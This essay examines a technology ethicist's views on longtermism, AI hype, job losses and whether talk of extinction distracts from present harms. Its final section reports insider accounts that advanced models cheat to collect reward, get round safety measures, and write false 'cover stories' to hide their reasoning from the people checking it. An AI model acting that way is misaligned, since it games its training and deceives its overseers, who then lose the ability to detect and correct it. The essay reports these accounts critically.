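Bowles also seems to think that wellbeing is not all that matters. In *Should we be polite to chatbots?*, from early 2023, he calls the claim that our words can harm a chatbot far-fetched. Yet he would worry if people stopped feeling that needless hostility towards one was wrong, because they would be losing "a small part of what makes us ethical people". He takes this from Immanuel Kant, who thought that cruelty to animals makes people harder towards each other. A utilitarian could agree because harder people cause more suffering, but Bowles also cares about the rude person's character.

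Refusing to add up benefits across people weakens the expected-lives sum more than any other longtermist argument. Some philosophers compare individuals' claims one at a time and help whoever has the strongest. If the health charity in the earlier example of two $10 million projects treats 400,000 people and saves 2,000, each patient gains a 1 in 200 chance of survival. The extinction project gives each living person a one in a million chance, so each patient's claim is 5,000 times as strong, and adding a trillion future people doesn't change that. global dis:connect quotes an extreme version of the sum from Bostrom, in which cutting the risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" outweighs saving a billion lives many times over, but no individual has much of a claim to a benefit that small.

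Worry about AI can pass the same test. If Ord's figure of one in ten is right and the catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, a policy that cut the risk to 9 per cent would give each person an extra 1 in 100 chance of survival, twice what the charity gives each patient. The comparison then depends on how large the danger is and whether the policy works.

Greaves and MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that their view does not depend on utilitarianism. Someone may believe that we must never do certain things to people, and that we may favour our own families. They say such a person should still choose the option that does by far the most good when the stakes are large enough, because paying for research to prevent a catastrophe usually violates nobody's rights and need not demand a great sacrifice. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects utilitarianism because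 it might permit terrible acts. It is less persuasive if Bowles objects to adding up lives, because the stakes become so large by adding up the lives of future people.

Ord offers other reasons in *The Precipice* that suit Bowles better. Ord argues that we would betray earlier generations if we lost everything they handed down to us, and that a civilisation that gambles with its own survival lacks prudence and patience. These claims concern loyalty and character, which Bowles already takes seriously when he writes about climate change. They give people a reason to prevent extinction without implying that preventing it matters more than everything else.

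Persson and Savulescu raise a problem that utilitarians face too. MacAskill is optimistic about the future because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu accept this but reply that harm is much easier to cause than good. Anyone with a car could kill a crowd today, but hardly anyone could save as many people. People also do great harm by accident, or while pursuing small benefits for themselves and their families. And the worst suffering is more intense than the greatest pleasure.

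If they are right, the expected-lives sum could even change sign. Suppose a life in a good future is worth 1 and a life in a bad future is worth minus 3, because suffering can be so intense. With a probability *p* of the good future, the average life is worth:

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

This is positive only if the good future is more than 75 per cent likely. Below that, by the utilitarian's method, a project that helps humanity survive makes things worse on average. Persson and Savulescu suggest that painless extinction would be better than some of the catastrophes they describe. Someone who rejects utilitarianism can refuse that conclusion, since people alive today have a claim to go on living whatever the average is.

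They also doubt that longtermism will ever win enough support to shape the future, because people care most about themselves, those close to them and the near term. They propose moral enhancement, possibly by biological means, to make people less partial. Bowles proposes nothing so drastic, but he shares their concern about accidents. Just as the officials in his cobra story wanted fewer snakes, an AI company could do enormous damage without wanting to hurt anyone.

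## Harms from the AI boom, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the British government adopted a plan to spread AI through the economy and public services. In *On AI maximalism*, a blog post from early that year, Bowles called most of the political enthusiasm posturing and offered some "equally rushed, speculative reactions" of his own. He agreed with the political scientist Ben Ansell that the government looked "shockingly credulous". He wrote that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, expected AI to double productivity in five years, although nobody serious in technology did.

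Doubling in five years would take growth of about 15 per cent a year. The government's own announcement cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add up to 1.5 percentage points a year, or about 8 per cent over five years. Even that would be a large gain for Britain, where output per hour has grown by well under 1 per cent a year since the 2008 financial crisis.

Bowles expected the enthusiasm for AI to push precaution out of fashion. Companies that had never liked ethics work could now dismiss it as "woke obstruction" and cut it, as they were already cutting diversity programmes. But he thought the same companies would end up hiring people like him to clean up, because "without mitigation, the harms will happen". Cleaning up later is a poor substitute for checking first. If a bank finds a fault in its lending model two years after launch, which it could have fixed by testing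 beforehand, it can pay compensation, but some people will already have missed the chance to buy a house. Bowles thought better companies would keep their ethics work going, and he expected to work with them more.

He also saw a political risk, because most of the public feared AI, for good reasons and bad, and politicians were telling them they were wrong. Bowles believed the threat to jobs was "real and looming" and that no government was close to ready for it. Unless AI soon made people's lives outside work much better, they would see only the losses. He expected this to end in mass protests that could bring other parties to power, probably on the far right, though he thought the left might benefit too. In a 2024 interview for the podcast *Content and AI*, he had already been pessimistic about people's long-term place in an AI economy.

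"Present harms" is therefore only a rough description of what worries Bowles. Chatbots were already inventing references in early 2025, but mass unemployment, and a far-right government coming to power because of it, were forecasts. Humanity would survive both, but they would still be enormous harms. When he wrote about catastrophe in this period, he usually had politics in mind. After his stay in North Carolina, he warned that American foreign policy could leave the world "one flashpoint away from global disaster" for many years.

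### Plausibility and profit

Bowles objects to the word "hallucinate" for chatbots making things up, because it suggests an absent-minded professor, and he prefers "fabricate". He accepts that the design is partly to blame, since these systems produce probable text and learn from huge datasets. As far as he knew, nobody had made a substantial effort to sift that data for credibility. This is a little unfair, because OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 described filtering web pages for quality, though such a filter can still let through false pages that resemble good writing.

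Bowles mainly accuses AI companies of valuing plausibility over accuracy. He argues that they could have built systems that made their limits clear, but that a machine which seems to know everything gets people talking and attracts investment. He offers no evidence about what any particular company decided. Some evidence came later that year, when researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the industry's usual tests reward guessing.

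Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer cost a quarter of a point, guessing would be worth:

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.125

Admitting ignorance would then be the better policy. People choose the scoring rule, so Bowles was right that fabrication partly reflects what developers value. But they could have chosen a bad rule out of habit, without thinking of investors.

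In another post from 2025 he describes helping a client make the case for responsible technology. He supplied arguments about lower risk, new revenue and cost savings, but warned the client not to rely on them alone. If a team says ethics is worth doing because it makes money, it has no grounds to object when somebody proposes something horrifying that makes more. For example, designers at a subscription company might defend an easy cancellation button because it saves £2 million a year in complaints. If a consultant then shows that hiding the button would bring in £5 million, the designers should hide it by their own argument.

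Bowles also suggests appealing to the organisation's mission and to employees' sense of duty or integrity. One of his tools is the "Sunlight Test", in which people imagine their decision as headline news. He found that middle and senior managers resisted such arguments more than the people at the very top.

### Leaving the industry

By the end of the year Bowles was leaving the industry. In *Rediscovering the ethical heart of design*, Bowles (2025) said that the technology industry was retreating from responsibility even as people became more aware of its moral effects, much as he had predicted. He complained that design too often served "the false gods of metrics and efficiency", and that the industry was eagerly adopting methods that turned its own work into a commodity. He still loved technology and design but disliked the business around them, and he blamed LinkedIn's "wretched desperation"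 for much of his decision to leave. He did not plan to hand his new work to a machine, because he thinks the value of philosophy lies in doing the thinking yourself.

His main project for 2025 was a new book of short essays for people who build technology. He planned to cover how to anticipate harms that haven't happened yet, and whether the whole effort is futile under capitalism. He gave no title or publication date in his posts that year. In a 2026 editorial on futures studies for academics, Bowles and colleagues argue that good work on the future rests on empirical evidence and can build resilience to change even though nobody can predict exactly what will happen.

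### The jobs forecast

Bowles's forecast about jobs had no date or number, which makes it hard to prove wrong. Call centres are a sensible place to test it, because chatbots do much the same work. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts global headcount 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier. Employment has clearly changed direction, but the decline is slow, at about 2 per cent a year. It coincides with the spread of chatbots, though timing alone can't show that they caused it.

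In the Philippines, one of the main destinations for outsourced office work, employment was still rising. In the Straits Times column *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), J.C. Punongbayan puts the outsourcing industry's 2025 size at about 1.9 million workers and $40 billion in revenue, and sees entry-level openings as the harder problem.

AI might cause both trends. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that labour moves across borders more easily when language does. An earlier study found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 per cent, and another found that AI raised workers' hourly productivity by an average of 14 per cent. A company with the same number of calls to answer would therefore need about 12 per cent fewer people. If it closed an American call centre with 1,000 workers and hired 880 in Manila, global employment would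 fall while Philippine employment rose. Other researchers expect call centres to survive because AI still does some things badly.

Bowles has some support from call centre work, an occupation exposed to AI, but the large job losses he expected have not happened there so far. The call centre figures reflect only the AI that companies already use, and losses could speed up as they adopt stronger models. His political prediction is further from coming true. Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, led British opinion polls for much of 2025, but it campaigned mainly on immigration.

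### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics of the 2023 pause letter argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms like these. Bowles doesn't make that argument in his 2025 posts, which don't mention extinction, and in 2023 he had listed smarter-than-human machines among his concerns, alongside jobs and weapons. He comes closest to the critics' argument when he writes that "potential sells", but he was writing about chatbots that answer as if they knew everything. He didn't extend the point to warnings about extinction, which some critics think also help sell AI by making it seem powerful.

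*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the distraction argument into steps. Its proponents say that extinction talk has effects, such as more hype and investment, that distract from real harms. For each effect, we need to know whether it happened, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it distracts anyone. Investment in AI rose after 2022, but hundreds of millions of people had started using chatbots, which would have attracted investors anyway. More investment could also draw more scrutiny to present harms. The analysis takes one version more seriously, in which technology executives resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves. That could well delay action on current harms, but executives resisted regulation long before anyone asked them about extinction.

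The best direct test concerns public opinion. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent between groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter.

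The frightening headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The capability rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 rise could have been chance. If the distraction argument were right about the public, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen.

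One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and if all of them had been false, about three or four would have passed the usual 5 per cent test by chance. They therefore applied a stricter standard, which this result narrowly missed. It didn't recur in the larger third experiment, where the rating rose by a statistically insignificant 0.11. Participants in every group of that experiment thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

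This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, at least straight away. It is much weaker evidence about governments and funders, because a survey respondent can rate two dangers highly, but a minister with time for one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes was also careful to say, in a University of Zurich press release, that debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

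### AlgorithmWatch's version

AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning research organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, set out its position in September 2025 in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Müller and Spielkamp write that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, but they object to making artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with human-level abilities in all areas, the centre of the debate. They argue that forecasters treat its arrival as a fact that policy must adapt to, when policy could also help decide whether anyone builds it. They also object that a surveyed expert's guess about extinction is a personal judgement, unlike the observed frequency of heads in repeated coin tosses, and that multiplying the guess by trillions of future lives makes it look more precise than it is.

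They think the two camps could in principle learn from each other, but that this is prevented by a method in which the expected loss from extinction always outweighs a violation of someone's rights today. This is a fair objection to strong longtermism, but it doesn't apply to people whose fear is for those now alive.

Müller and Spielkamp also suspect that longtermists neglect dangers with complicated causes. In their example, human rights violations weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a threat to civilisation. Bowles describes a similar chain, from lost jobs to protests to the far right. Such chains are hard to quantify, and each extra link makes the prediction more likely to fail. Müller and Spielkamp acknowledge that showing a systematic bias would take empirical research.

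As evidence that money and influence have moved, they cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, gave to AI safety. They also cite a fellow it placed in the office of Martin Heinrich, later one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. These examples show that one side had resources and access, but to show distraction we would also need to know where the money and time would have gone otherwise. Open Philanthropy's other big causes included malaria and farm animals, so money taken from AI safety might have gone to mosquito nets rather than research on biased algorithms. Only one of the Senate's nine AI forums was about doomsday scenarios, while others covered work, elections and privacy. The European Union's AI Act likewise covers AI used in hiring and policing as well as large-scale risks from the most powerful models.

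Bowles and AlgorithmWatch both want affected people to take part in decisions, distrust the concentration of power in a few companies, and doubt that adding up benefits can settle moral questions. But Müller and Spielkamp name longtermism as a cause of the neglect they describe, while Bowles blames companies' neglect of harms on their appetite for money and the political mood.

### Warnings from inside the companies

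Müller and Spielkamp wrote that long-term risk is a convenient worry for AI companies because it doesn't threaten their profits. If AI stays under control, they keep making money, and if it doesn't, money no longer matters. This argument was harder to maintain by November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies and reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. A company that held back its strongest models or stopped training new ones would lose sales.

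According to the sources, developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at collecting the reward by cheating, including by getting round safety measures. Bowles had described the same basic fault in his example of an AI that sells its owner's house. Developers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it misbehaving, but the sources reported that the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people checking it. Here a present harm overlaps with a long-term danger, because a chatbot that invents a reference and a model that invents an innocent explanation may both have learned to produce whatever satisfies the people checking. Only the invented explanation makes it hard for people to notice that they have lost control of the model.

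The sources, who were anonymous and in some cases outside the two companies, said the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Mills adds that unreleased models had already caused serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The sources did not forecast extinction, but if these accounts are right, their concern about control applies to systems that already exist.

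Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Bowles described the same problem to his client, though the stakes here are much higher. A company that values safety only because customers like it has no reason to hold back a dangerous model that customers would like more. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

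Some insiders wanted the companies to keep their strongest models internal and offer outsiders only products built with them. Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", since a company can cause harm through its own use. The proposal would also worsen the concentration of power that Bowles complained about in 2023, because the public would be debating systems it could not use.
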